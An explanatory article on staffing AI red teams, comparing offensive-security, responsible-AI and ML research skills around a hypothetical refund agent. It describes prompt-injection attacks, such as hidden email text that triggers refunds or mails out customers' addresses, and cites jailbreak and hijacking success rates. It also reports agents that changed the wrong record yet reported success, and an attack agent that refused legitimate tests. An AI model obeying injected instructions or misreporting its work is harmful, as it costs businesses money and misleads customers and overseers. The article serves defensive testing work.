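# Staffing AI red teams: combining offensive-security, responsible-AI and machine-learning research skills

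## What an AI red team tests and which skills it needs

An AI red team deliberately tries to make an AI system fail so that it can report the flaws to the system's owner. The name comes from war games. In Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia's forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there through the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency, which began using red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems. Companies later took up the practice, and a cyber red team today simulates attacks on an organisation's software, networks and staff.

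Some AI developers were already using the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but it became common in the field only afterwards. People use it loosely, for anything from an afternoon of typing hostile questions into a chatbot to a simulated break-in that lasts for weeks. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a talk by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues from Google and DeepMind at the hacker conference DEF CON, distinguishes red teaming from adversarial testing. In the talk, adversarial testing means running individual attacks, such as prompts meant to draw out toxic or biased text, usually against one safety policy. Red teaming means simulating an adversary from start to finish, beginning with who the attacker is, what they want and what they are capable of. The distinction matters for staffing because someone who is good at one of these jobs may be useless at the other.

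### The three professions

Offensive security is authorised hacking, including penetration testing and cyber red teaming. Responsible-AI teams assess harms to users and society, such as bias, dangerous advice and harmful content. Machine-learning (ML) researchers study how models learn and fail, and some of them specialise in attacking models. In an introduction to its AI red team, the chip designer NVIDIA assigns technical vulnerabilities to offensive security, harm-and-abuse scenarios to responsible AI, and model vulnerabilities to ML researchers.

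An offensive-security tester starts from a threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what access, resources and aim. Before testing begins, the tester and the system's owner sign rules of engagement, a written agreement on what testers may touch, how, when, and whom they must tell. The tester then maps the servers and accounts, looks for an unpatched program or an overly broad permission, and uses it to get further into the system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools for this work as mature, citing Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many attack programs, and Metasploit, a library of ready-made exploits. A finding is a series of steps that took the tester from a given starting point to specific data or a specific degree of control, and anyone who repeats the steps will get the same result. The owner can often fix the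 flaw with a small code change.

Responsible-AI staff start by considering the people a system affects. They use little software and work mainly with a written policy on what the system must never do, sets of prompts that imitate different kinds of user, scoring guides, and a list of experts to call. Sinha and colleagues suggest psychologists or sociologists for psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists when the concern is help with weapons. A finding is an answer, or more often a pattern across many answers, that would hurt somebody. This harm can occur without an attacker and while every component works as its designers intended.

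An ML researcher studies the model itself. The standard attacks in the research literature are evasion (crafting an input that makes the model err), poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from), extraction (copying a model by collecting its answers), inversion (reconstructing training data from those answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). The tools are datasets, computing time and research code. Sinha and colleagues complain that much of this code is unmaintained and doesn't account for the software around the model. A finding is the share of prompts on which an attack works, compared with a baseline and preferably measured on more than one model.

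The professions differ on what counts as a finding. A penetration tester may dismiss an attack that works three times in a hundred, and a researcher may consider one working exploit merely anecdotal. A mixed team, meaning a red team with at least two of the three professions working on the same system, has to settle such differences before it can write a joint report. NVIDIA prefers to put the skills on the same or adjacent teams and calls the gain in learning and effectiveness "undeniable". Its evidence is that hackers on the team have contributed to academic papers and data scientists have earned CVEs, the public catalogue numbers for software vulnerabilities. This supports the claim about learning but doesn't show whether the team finds more flaws than separate teams would. The team also consists of security professionals and data scientists, so it covers only two of the three professions.

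### What there is to test

The refund agent is a hypothetical customer-service AI at an online retailer. It reads email, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval. The retailer rents the model from a vendor, which fine-tuned it on the retailer's old support emails.

The agent has six parts a tester can attack. The training data includes the vendor's general collection of text and those old emails, with whatever customers wrote in them. The model takes in text and produces more text. The prompts and retrieved content are everything the model reads when it handles a case: the retailer's standing instructions and refund policy, the order record, pages from the help centre, and the customer's email. The tools and permissions determine what the agent can do, which here is search orders, pay refunds and send email. Hosting covers the servers, logs and passwords.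 The users are customers and the staff who handle exceptions, but a tester also counts any stranger who knows the support address.

A model-level flaw is a failure that a tester can show by querying the model alone, such as bad safety advice. A system-level flaw depends on the software, data, permissions or people around the model. If an order search returns any customer's record to anyone who quotes an order number, even a careful model will give out addresses. A chained flaw appears only when someone combines two or more weaknesses, often of different kinds. In an example from NVIDIA, developers pass a language model's output straight into Python's exec or eval functions, which run text as program code, so an attacker who can steer the output can run commands on the server. Someone who tests only the model will just report some odd output, and a code reviewer who doesn't test the model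 may assume that the text comes from a trusted source.

So nobody can judge how severe a model's flaw is by examining the model alone. Sinha and colleagues note that components that are safe alone can be vulnerable in combination, and that good controls can make a system secure even when its components are insecure.

The same paper, which comes from Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and argues for merging AI and cyber red teams, sorts risks into three layers:

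- Conventional cybersecurity risks concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, is an example.
- AI-specific technical risks need knowledge of models to find or fix. An example is membership inference, which could reveal that a given patient's record was in a medical dataset.
- Socio-technical risks involve people and society, such as a chatbot whose replies damage a user's mental health.

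The layers match the three professions fairly neatly, but actual failures span more than one layer. Membership inference, for example, is an AI-specific technique that results in an ordinary breach of confidentiality. The taxonomy is a decent checklist for what a team may have forgotten, but it is a poor way to divide the work if each group stays inside its own layer.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the attack that most often crosses the layers in systems like the refund agent. An attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose a customer emails that a kettle arrived broken and adds, in white text on a white background, that the support desk has already verified the claim and that the agent should refund the last five orders. A human reader sees only the complaint about the kettle, but the model receives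 the hidden text together with the rest of the email, the retailer's policy and the order record as one continuous run of text.

Prompt injection has a precedent in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which force the database to treat the form's contents as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that prompt injection has no equivalent fix because a language model doesn't separate data from instructions. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Training and filters can make an attack less likely to work, but they add the distinction to a technology that doesn't have it built in. David C also reports that many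 colleagues with a background in web security assume the two attacks are alike. His observation isn't a survey, but it is relevant to whether an existing security team can take on the work without help.

He advises assuming that anyone who writes content the agent reads can also use the agent's tools. Under that assumption, any stranger with an email account could get the refund agent to issue a refund with one well-worded sentence.

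How often a prompt injection works depends heavily on the model and its surroundings. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of zero successes across 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5. However, this was the developer's own test, and if each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero out of 129 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

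Fixed tests also make a system look safer than it is when its developers have hardened it against known attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed this with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and hijacked each model at least once.

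### Why one test is not enough

A language model usually picks each token at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the same email can get a refund on one attempt and a refusal on another. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. More recent success rates are lower but also rise with repeated attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes benchmark results in which attackers beat Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

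If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that formula gives about 38% within 15 attempts, nearly twice the measured figure, and for CAISI's five attacks it gives practically 100%. The formula probably overestimates because success rates vary between attacks. Some work on nearly every try and others hardly ever, and repeating the latter adds little. Testers therefore need many different attacks as well as many repeats of each.

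Repeated trials matter even when nobody is attacking, because a retailer wants its honest customers to get the right result every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k to measure this consistency. It is the chance that all k independent trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent completes a task c times in n trials, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k trials from the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k from all the trials. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, which is more relevant to an attacker who needs only one success.

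In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models through 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and order changes, 20 times each. Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts but completed only 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The researchers graded the final state of the database rather than what the agent told the customer. This mattered because some agents changed the wrong record and then reported success.

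In 2.0% of Opus 5's failed attempts, or roughly one in 150 attempts overall, the agent changed something and left it wrong. At that rate, a tester would need about 450 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. Few penetration testers or ethics reviewers would think to run the same polite request that many times.

### A skill table for the refund agent

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 paper, lists the ordinary failures of customer-service agents as wrong information, policy breaches, unfinished transactions and misread intentions. The table below adds failures caused by hostile customers and careless engineering. The flaws are invented for illustration, and the last column is a judgement about what each profession's usual training would lead its members to try.

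| | Flaw | Kind | Skill to find it | Skill to judge severity | Who would probably miss it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order search shows any customer's record to anyone who quotes the number | System-level | Offensive security | Privacy law | Responsible AI, ML researchers |
| 2 | Log store full of customers' emails is open to the internet | System-level | Offensive security | Offensive security, privacy law | Responsible AI, ML researchers |
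| 3 | Hidden text in an email triggers a refund that the retailer does not owe | System-level | Offensive security or ML research, with practice in prompt injection | Payments and fraud | Responsible AI |
| 4 | Hidden text makes the agent use its wide search permission and mail other customers' addresses to the attacker | Chained | ML research and offensive security | Privacy law, offensive security | All three: each sees at most half |
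| 5 | A story of bereavement wins an exception, and no limit applies across accounts, so a fraud ring repeats it | Chained | Responsible AI and offensive security | Fraud, responsible AI | All three: each sees at most half |
| 6 | A string of meaningless characters, which a search program found, overrides the refund policy | Model-level | ML research | Offensive security | Offensive security, responsible AI |
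| 7 | Model repeats a phone number from an old support email | Model-level | ML research | Privacy law, responsible AI | Offensive security, responsible AI |
| 8 | Agent refunds the wrong order in a small share of runs | System-level | ML research, with access to the order database | Finance, customer service | Offensive security, responsible AI |
| 9 | Model turns down more valid claims when the email is in non-native English | Model-level | Responsible AI | Responsible AI, discrimination law | Offensive security, ML researchers |
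| 10 | Model tells a customer to post back a swollen battery | Model-level | Responsible AI | Product safety | Offensive security, ML researchers |

The severity column often lists someone other than the person who found the flaw, and several rows list none of the three professions. An ML researcher can measure how often the attack in row 6 works, but someone who understands the payment system has to say whether it costs the retailer $200 or $200,000. In row 5, the obvious fix is to make the model ignore bereavement, which protects the money but harms people who really are bereaved. A fraud specialist may not consider that harm. CAISI had the same problem with its hijacking tests. Its 57% average gave equal weight to sending a harmless email and running a malicious script, so CAISI also reported each task separately.

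A security team would probably find the flaw in row 3, because it deals with untrusted input every day. But if David C is right about his colleagues, the danger is that the team would then recommend a filter and consider the flaw fixed.

Counting rows is a poor way to choose a team, because ten different flaws would give a different tally and some people have skills from more than one column. Some hackers have trained models, for example, and some ethicists write good code. The table is more useful when readers apply it to their own system and replace the professions with their colleagues' names.

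### The staffing decision

Whoever commissions the testing has to decide who owns the work, who joins, and for which systems. It is best to start with the third question, since most organisations cannot give every AI feature three kinds of specialist. Brunner and colleagues offered a rough guide from Google's practice. They thought a classic red team might be enough for a machine-learning API, a model that other software calls as a service. During model development, they would have the classic team attack the infrastructure and supply chain while ML specialists work alongside the researchers and others test the model's behaviour. For products with a model built in, they wanted all three kinds of specialist. This is practitioners' opinion from 2023, before agents that could issue refunds were common. The refund agent still clearly belongs in the last group, because it reads strangers' mail,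 spends money, and deals with people who may be upset.

For an internal tool that can only summarise meetings, a few days of a security tester's time might be enough, with a responsible-AI colleague reading a sample of the summaries. The tool would need more testing if the meetings were about medical cases or dismissals.

Ownership is harder to split than testing. For the refund agent, one team has to write the threat model, agree the rules of engagement and answer for the final report, and its habits will shape what everyone else looks for. A security team may leave rows 9 and 10 out of the plan, and a responsible-AI team may not ask about the log store. The retailer then has to decide which outsiders join, for how many days, and whether they join early enough to influence the plan or only comment on the results.

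## Assigning the work to the offensive-security team

The simplest option is to have the refund agent tested by the people who already attack the retailer's website, servers and staff. They have permission to break things, and they know whom to call when something goes wrong. The argument for choosing them is that real attackers take the easiest way in, which often runs through ordinary software, and that cyber red teams already know how to plan a test and report the results.

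### The cheapest way in

Much academic work on attacking models uses gradients. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most change the model's output, so researchers can use it to quickly find an input that fools the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether criminals do this too. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misread them). They also studied data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that security practitioners had known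 about for decades.

This sample consists of pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would leave out any page that an attacker had refined until the detector confidently let it through. In their slides, the researchers ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Later work repeats the claim without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it and adds that outsiders can neither see such a detector's gradients nor easily query it. That reason doesn't apply to the refund agent, which answers anyone who emails it. An attacker without gradients can also make more guesses instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes,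 keeps the best and repeats.

Security expertise can be enough to beat a model. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could query but not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that both relied only on their expertise in phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the number of queries is a poor guide to how much work an attack takes. Two teams in one contest are limited evidence, but they suggest that attacking a model doesn't always require an ML researcher.

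Production systems also put many other components in front of the model. Facebook's spam detection, another of the paper's case studies, has several layers that mix ML with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. A spammer has to get past every layer, and cyber red teams are used to attacking systems with layered defenses.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its case studies are better evidence that an attack is possible than that anyone is using it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed them and found recurring problems with treating them as real-world attacks. In some cases, academics had carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who would do it maliciously. In some, the attack wouldn't have given a real attacker what they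 wanted.

In the IBM article *How red teaming helps safeguard the infrastructure behind AI models*, Owen-Jackson describes how criminals set up a fake profile of the genetic-testing company 23andMe on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. They offered a model that could steal passwords for Amazon's cloud service, and users downloaded it thousands of times before someone reported it. The criminals didn't have to fool any model, because their victims ran a hostile file.

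Microsoft's AI red team has also found ordinary flaws in AI products. In a generative-AI application that processes video, it found a server-side request forgery, a well-known web flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, wrote in SC Media after tests of more than 100 generative-AI applications that "Traditional security exploits still rule." He wasn't reporting a count, and a team with roots in security would probably look for such exploits first. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this problem with the example of a bank, where a tester who carries lockpicks can test the doors but may have trouble talking their way past the staff.

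The argument that attackers take the cheapest path supports testing the whole system, including the model, which is sometimes on that path. Suppose a fraudster spends 10 cents per email on new accounts, and one email in a hundred gets an undeserved refund from the retailer's agent. Each success costs about $10 and brings in up to $200, while breaking into the retailer's payment server might take a skilled person weeks. The model is then the weakest point, and the attack requires neither gradients nor hacking skill. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) notes that curious users, rather than elite hackers, discovered many of the most significant prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). The case studies in Apruzzese and colleagues' paper are spam and phishing detectors, which don't issue refunds as this agent does.

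### Working habits and tools

A security team would save the retailer some organisational work. Sinha and colleagues want the red team and the system's owner to agree on the scope, the testers' legal protection and the timetable for publishing before testing starts. For the refund agent, somebody has to decide whether testers may trigger real refunds, who reverses them, and what testers should do if they open a real customer's record. The security team has probably already answered similar questions about the payment system.

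Cyber red teams also build profiles of likely attackers from a company's own logs and from intelligence that other organisations share. Sinha and colleagues pass on the criticism that AI red teams, by contrast, pursue higher success rates without asking whether an attacker has an easier route. For example, before spending a week getting a chatbot to reveal a dangerous recipe, a red teamer should check whether a web search finds it.

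Security professionals also have a routine for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately and delays publication while the vendor works on a fix. A background in security doesn't guarantee that people follow it. The security firm Dreadnode built an AI agent that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. Its researchers then published some of the model's answers word for word, including steps for chemical synthesis and shellcode loaders (programs that run an attacker's code). One of them, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, had helped create two of Microsoft's AI attack tools. He confirmed in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) that he hadn't coordinated disclosure with Meta.

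The advantage in tools has shrunk since Sinha and colleagues complained in 2025 about unmaintained research code. According to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), the open-source tools garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo all had new releases in September or October 2026. The site hasn't tested them, and a recent release doesn't show that a tool is good. But a security team can now get a maintained tool for attacking language models about as easily as an ML researcher can get Metasploit.

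### Counting papers

Sinha and colleagues support their case with an earlier review, by most of the same researchers, of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. The review recorded which stages of a test each paper mentioned. None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement work (agreeing on goals and rules), scanning for exposed services, analysing which weaknesses were usable, or exploiting conventional software. All 99 reported exploiting an AI component. The cyber papers covered more of the stages, but none reported exploiting an AI component.

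The two groups each seem to do half the job, but this may partly reflect how anyone would sort the papers. A paper probably counts as AI red teaming because it attacks a model, so it isn't surprising that all 99 do.

Academic papers are also a poor sample of what working teams do. Penetration testers usually write confidential reports for clients, and a researcher who attacks a model on a university server has no client to agree rules with. Even if the 69 cyber papers were a random sample of tests, finding none that exploited an AI component would be compatible with about 4% of all tests doing so. Microsoft's AI red team is a clear exception, since CSO Online reports that it began by attacking ML systems the way security teams attacked everything else.

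The count is better evidence of what each group writes about, and so of what a newcomer would learn from its papers. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* describes a similar divide at DEF CON in 2024, based on impressions from talks and conversations. Most people there seemed to use "AI red-teaming" to mean testing with prompts, and implicitly treated attacks on the surrounding software as something else.

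Adversa AI, a company that sells AI red teaming, gives more detail on the review in *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*. The article says that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks and that 8 reported responsible disclosure. It also puts the share of jailbreaking at 85%, although 93 out of 99 is 94%, so its figures need some caution. These figures don't measure which kind of team finds more flaws in a given system.

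### Where security training falls short

Siva Kumar told CSO Online that his team's tool "broke" when GPT-4 arrived. The team's attacks on earlier ML systems didn't work on large language models, so it had to rebuild its tools and methods. This is one manager's recollection, without figures. It's also weaker evidence against using security staff than it first appears, because the tools that failed were already AI attack tools. ML researchers who had specialised in fooling image classifiers presumably had to start again too. The story is a better argument for a continuing training budget, because if a retailer sends its penetration testers on a single course in prompt injection, what they learn may soon be out of date.

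Keeping up has become harder since then. Help Net Security reports that the catalogue of attacks and prompt transformations has grown faster than any operator can master. One response is to use agents like Dreadnode's, which take a goal described in plain language, choose and run attacks, and have a language model score the results. Dreadnode reported an 85% success rate against Llama Scout, but that is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The agent also sometimes refuses legitimate tests because its underlying model mistakes them for real attacks. With such tools, a security tester needs to know less about each attack, but someone still has to choose goals that matter to the retailer and check the scoring.

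Penetration testers struggle with results that vary between runs mostly because of habit. They often prove a flaw once, wait for the fix, and repeat the attack once to confirm that it no longer works. Suppose an email with hidden text gets a refund from a retailer in 10% of runs, and the retailer installs a filter that does nothing. A single retest has a 90% chance of missing the flaw. If runs are independent, the tester must repeat the attack 29 times to bring that chance below 5%. Testers can easily learn to do this, and a script can run the repeats.

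Security teams already deal with flaws that can't be patched. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic across the internet and is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In such cases the industry blocks known exploits, makes attacks harder to carry out and adds layers of defence. For AI systems, they advise cyber red teams to report an unpatchable weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate flaw within it. Security catalogues already distinguish types of weakness (CWEs) from individual vulnerabilities (CVEs).

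In a report on the refund agent, the class would be "the agent obeys instructions in customers' emails", and instructions hidden in white text on a white background would be one example. A filter might stop the white text, but the class would remain, so the report would have to recommend limits on what the agent can do, such as requiring human approval for a second refund to the same account. A good security team knows how to write that recommendation, as long as it doesn't assume that prompt injection can be fixed the way SQL injection can.

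It's much harder to train a security team to look for harm that involves no attacker, because a threat model starts from who might cause harm. CSO Online describes how Air Canada's customer-service chatbot made up a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer relied on it, the case went to court, and the airline was held responsible for what its chatbot had said. A tester imitating a criminal would be unlikely to ask an ordinary, polite question about travelling to a funeral. The refund agent's advice about the swollen battery is the same kind of flaw.

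Microsoft responded by broadening its team, which at first dealt mainly with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of ML systems. It now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. The change shows that a company which started with the security approach decided it wasn't enough, though it doesn't show that the broader team finds more.

There is little good evidence on how ready security staff are for this work. Apruzzese and colleagues mention a 2022 survey by Grosse and others whose title quotes the reaction "Why do so?" to questions about securing ML, but it covered ML practitioners rather than penetration testers, and it predates ChatGPT. A retailer would learn more by giving its own testers a copy of the refund agent with half a dozen planted flaws, at least two of which involve no attacker, and seeing which ones they find in a week.

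### Whether AI needs separate institutions

Sinha and colleagues reject the broader conclusion, which some people draw from these differences, that AI systems differ in kind from software. People who hold this view say AI needs its own centres for coordinating disclosure and its own bug-bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They also worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

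*AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, the Cloud Security Alliance's version of an article from the vendor TrojAI, quotes the panellist Gavin Klondike, who calls AI red teaming "more holistic than traditional red teaming" because it includes safety, ethics and system behaviour. The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy* calls traditional red teaming "not adequate for AI". These are arguments for broader skills, which a company could add to an existing offensive-security team. The Cloud Security Alliance article even lists the security of supporting infrastructure among an AI red team's tasks.

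Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't distinguish between AI problems and software problems, so anyone who imitates an attacker has to consider both. They argue that AI systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as other software, even if the systems themselves differ in kind. They add that cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

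The reply is convincing for chained flaws, such as the email that makes the agent look up other customers' addresses and send them to the attacker. If one centre handled AI flaws and another handled software flaws, the first might receive a report that the model follows instructions from strangers and the second a report that a search permission is slightly too broad, and neither report would look like a data breach.

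It's less convincing for the swollen battery, where there is no attacker to imitate. The claim that vulnerabilities don't differ in kind is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Sinha and colleagues explain at length that AI has new failure modes, that many of its flaws have no known fix, and that disclosure may take longer and involve more parties. The historical comparison is imperfect too, because the move to the cloud mostly gave attackers new places to attack and didn't require penetration testers to judge whether a polite answer might injure a customer.

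People who want separate centres have a point about flaws that many models share. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a technique for extracting training data. OpenAI learned of the technique through disclosure and patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too. Telling one vendor about a shared flaw isn't enough. A specialist AI centre might have warned everyone, but so might an existing centre with better coordination.

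The Software Engineering Institute, where several of the paper's authors work, has chosen something in between. As it explains in the podcast *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT*, it saw a need for a dedicated AI security incident response team after nearly four decades in vulnerability management. The team is a specialist group inside the institute and handles conventional attacks, attacks on models and combinations of the two. A similar arrangement would be sensible for a company. The retailer could have a single address for reports of flaws and send each report to whoever can judge it.

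Sinha and colleagues recommend either adding AI expertise to cyber red teams or adding security expertise to AI red teams. Their paper therefore doesn't support assigning the refund agent to the penetration testers alone.

### When the assignment is sound

An offensive-security team can reasonably be responsible for the testing when most of the possible damage would come from attackers and a wrong answer would hurt few people. Examples include a network-intrusion detector and an internal assistant that answers engineers' questions about their servers.

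Much of the work on such systems is familiar to an offensive-security team. Owen-Jackson lists weak limits on how often outsiders can query a model, misconfigured permissions, and untrustworthy third-party components. A penetration tester would quickly spot the problem in one of the article's examples, where an assistant needs to read a user's meeting recordings but its plugin can read everything in that user's cloud storage.

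The team still needs some preparation and help:

- Its members should practise prompt injection on a copy of the system, and learn why a filter doesn't close the flaw.
- It needs a rule for repeated runs, both when it looks for a flaw and when it checks a fix. Reports should give a success rate and the number of attempts.
- It needs a way to model threats to ML and rank their severity. The documentation that Microsoft's *AI Red Team* page collects includes threat-modelling guidance, a taxonomy of ML failures, a severity scale for attacks and a training course. These are reasonable starting points, though a course certificate is no proof that a tester can find the flaws.
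- An ML specialist should be on call for results that the testers can't explain, and for any system that the company trains or fine-tunes itself.
- A responsible-AI colleague should read the plan before testing starts and have the authority to add to it. If the tests involve disturbing material, Sinha and colleagues also advise limiting testers' exposure and offering them support afterwards.

This isn't enough for the refund agent. The security team could lead the test, but the plan would have to include working days for the other two professions, since the team won't learn from an occasional phone call that the agent treats some customers worse than others.

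A retailer that doesn't employ such people can hire them. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* prices outside AI red teaming at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the full stack. A competent security team can probably do much of the basic automated testing itself with free tools. If so, the retailer would do better to spend the $25,000 on people who would think to ask about batteries and funerals.

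## Assigning the work to the responsible-AI team

The retailer could put a responsible-AI team in charge of testing the refund agent, because that team would ask about batteries and funerals without being told to. The argument for this is that many serious failures involve ordinary users and no attacker. To recognise these failures, a tester has to know something about the people affected, including how they talk and what they are likely to do with an answer.

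Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short code computed from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental errors. It doesn't reveal deliberate changes, because whoever alters the message can compute a new checksum. Detecting those changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a medical AI can keep its records safe from hackers and still harm patients because it is biased, and trying to steal the records wouldn't reveal the bias.

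### The Air Canada chatbot

The Air Canada failure is well documented because the customer took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares the same day. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept requests after travel. Moffatt booked a flight for the next day and later a flight home, then applied for the reduced rate but didn't get it. In February 2023, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

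Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website. He found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. He saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

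A penetration test wouldn't be designed to catch this error. Moffatt used only what any visitor can use and took no data. A security tester who happened to see the reply would have found a polite answer on the right subject with a working link. The tester would have noticed the error only by comparing the answer with the airline's policy. Judging how serious it was would also have required realising that someone whose grandmother has just died may book a flight before reading a second page.

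A customer-service supervisor who knew the fare rules might have caught the error too, so the case is a better argument for testing ordinary questions than for relying on any one profession. It is also weaker evidence about language models than people often assume, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and a scripted reply could have contained the same mistake. The test would be the same for either kind. For the refund agent, a tester would list every deadline, amount and exception in the retailer's policy, ask about each one the way a worried or grieving customer would, and compare the answers with the policy.

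### How well testers know the users

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They recruited the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others (snowball sampling). They excluded people whose work had nothing to do with harm to users, such as two who tested AI for textile factories. The participants included in-house testers, contractors, engineers who tested alongside another job, a product manager and five university researchers. Not all were on responsible-AI teams, and some described their job as imitating hackers, but all had dealt with harmful AI output.

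One participant worked on a psychological-therapy app whose developers had asked psychologists for guidance. The psychologists suggested standard questionnaires. These were sound in themselves, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, and the team shortened them because people lost patience. Although the psychologists knew their subject, they did not know how people would react to receiving the questionnaires from a chatbot.

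The testers didn't know the users very well either. Few drew on user research, and when the interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave answers as vague as "teenagers" or the platform's consumers. This weakens the case for a responsible-AI team that has never met the people it speaks for. Before assigning the refund agent to a responsible-AI team, the retailer should ask when the team's members last read support emails or sat with the staff who answer them.

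### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Ren and colleagues focus mostly on what happens inside the organisation and describe three patterns. The first, organisational resistance, is a refusal to make the substantial changes that a finding calls for. Most participants reported that testing began only after developers had built the software, when changes are expensive. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another contractor's team got into the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and the furious leaders ordered the team to stop.

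Organisational inertia means that testers find little because their workplace discourages them from looking hard. A researcher said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines and fall into the defenders' traps. Another participant's manager told testers not to bother with attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed them.

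The researchers use organisational "mediocracy" (their spelling) to mean that an organisation deals with the worst harms and then stops. An engineer at an e-commerce company told them the company would aim to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety. An outside expert tested a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would produce any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. Testing from such a list is unlikely to reveal harms that aren't on it.

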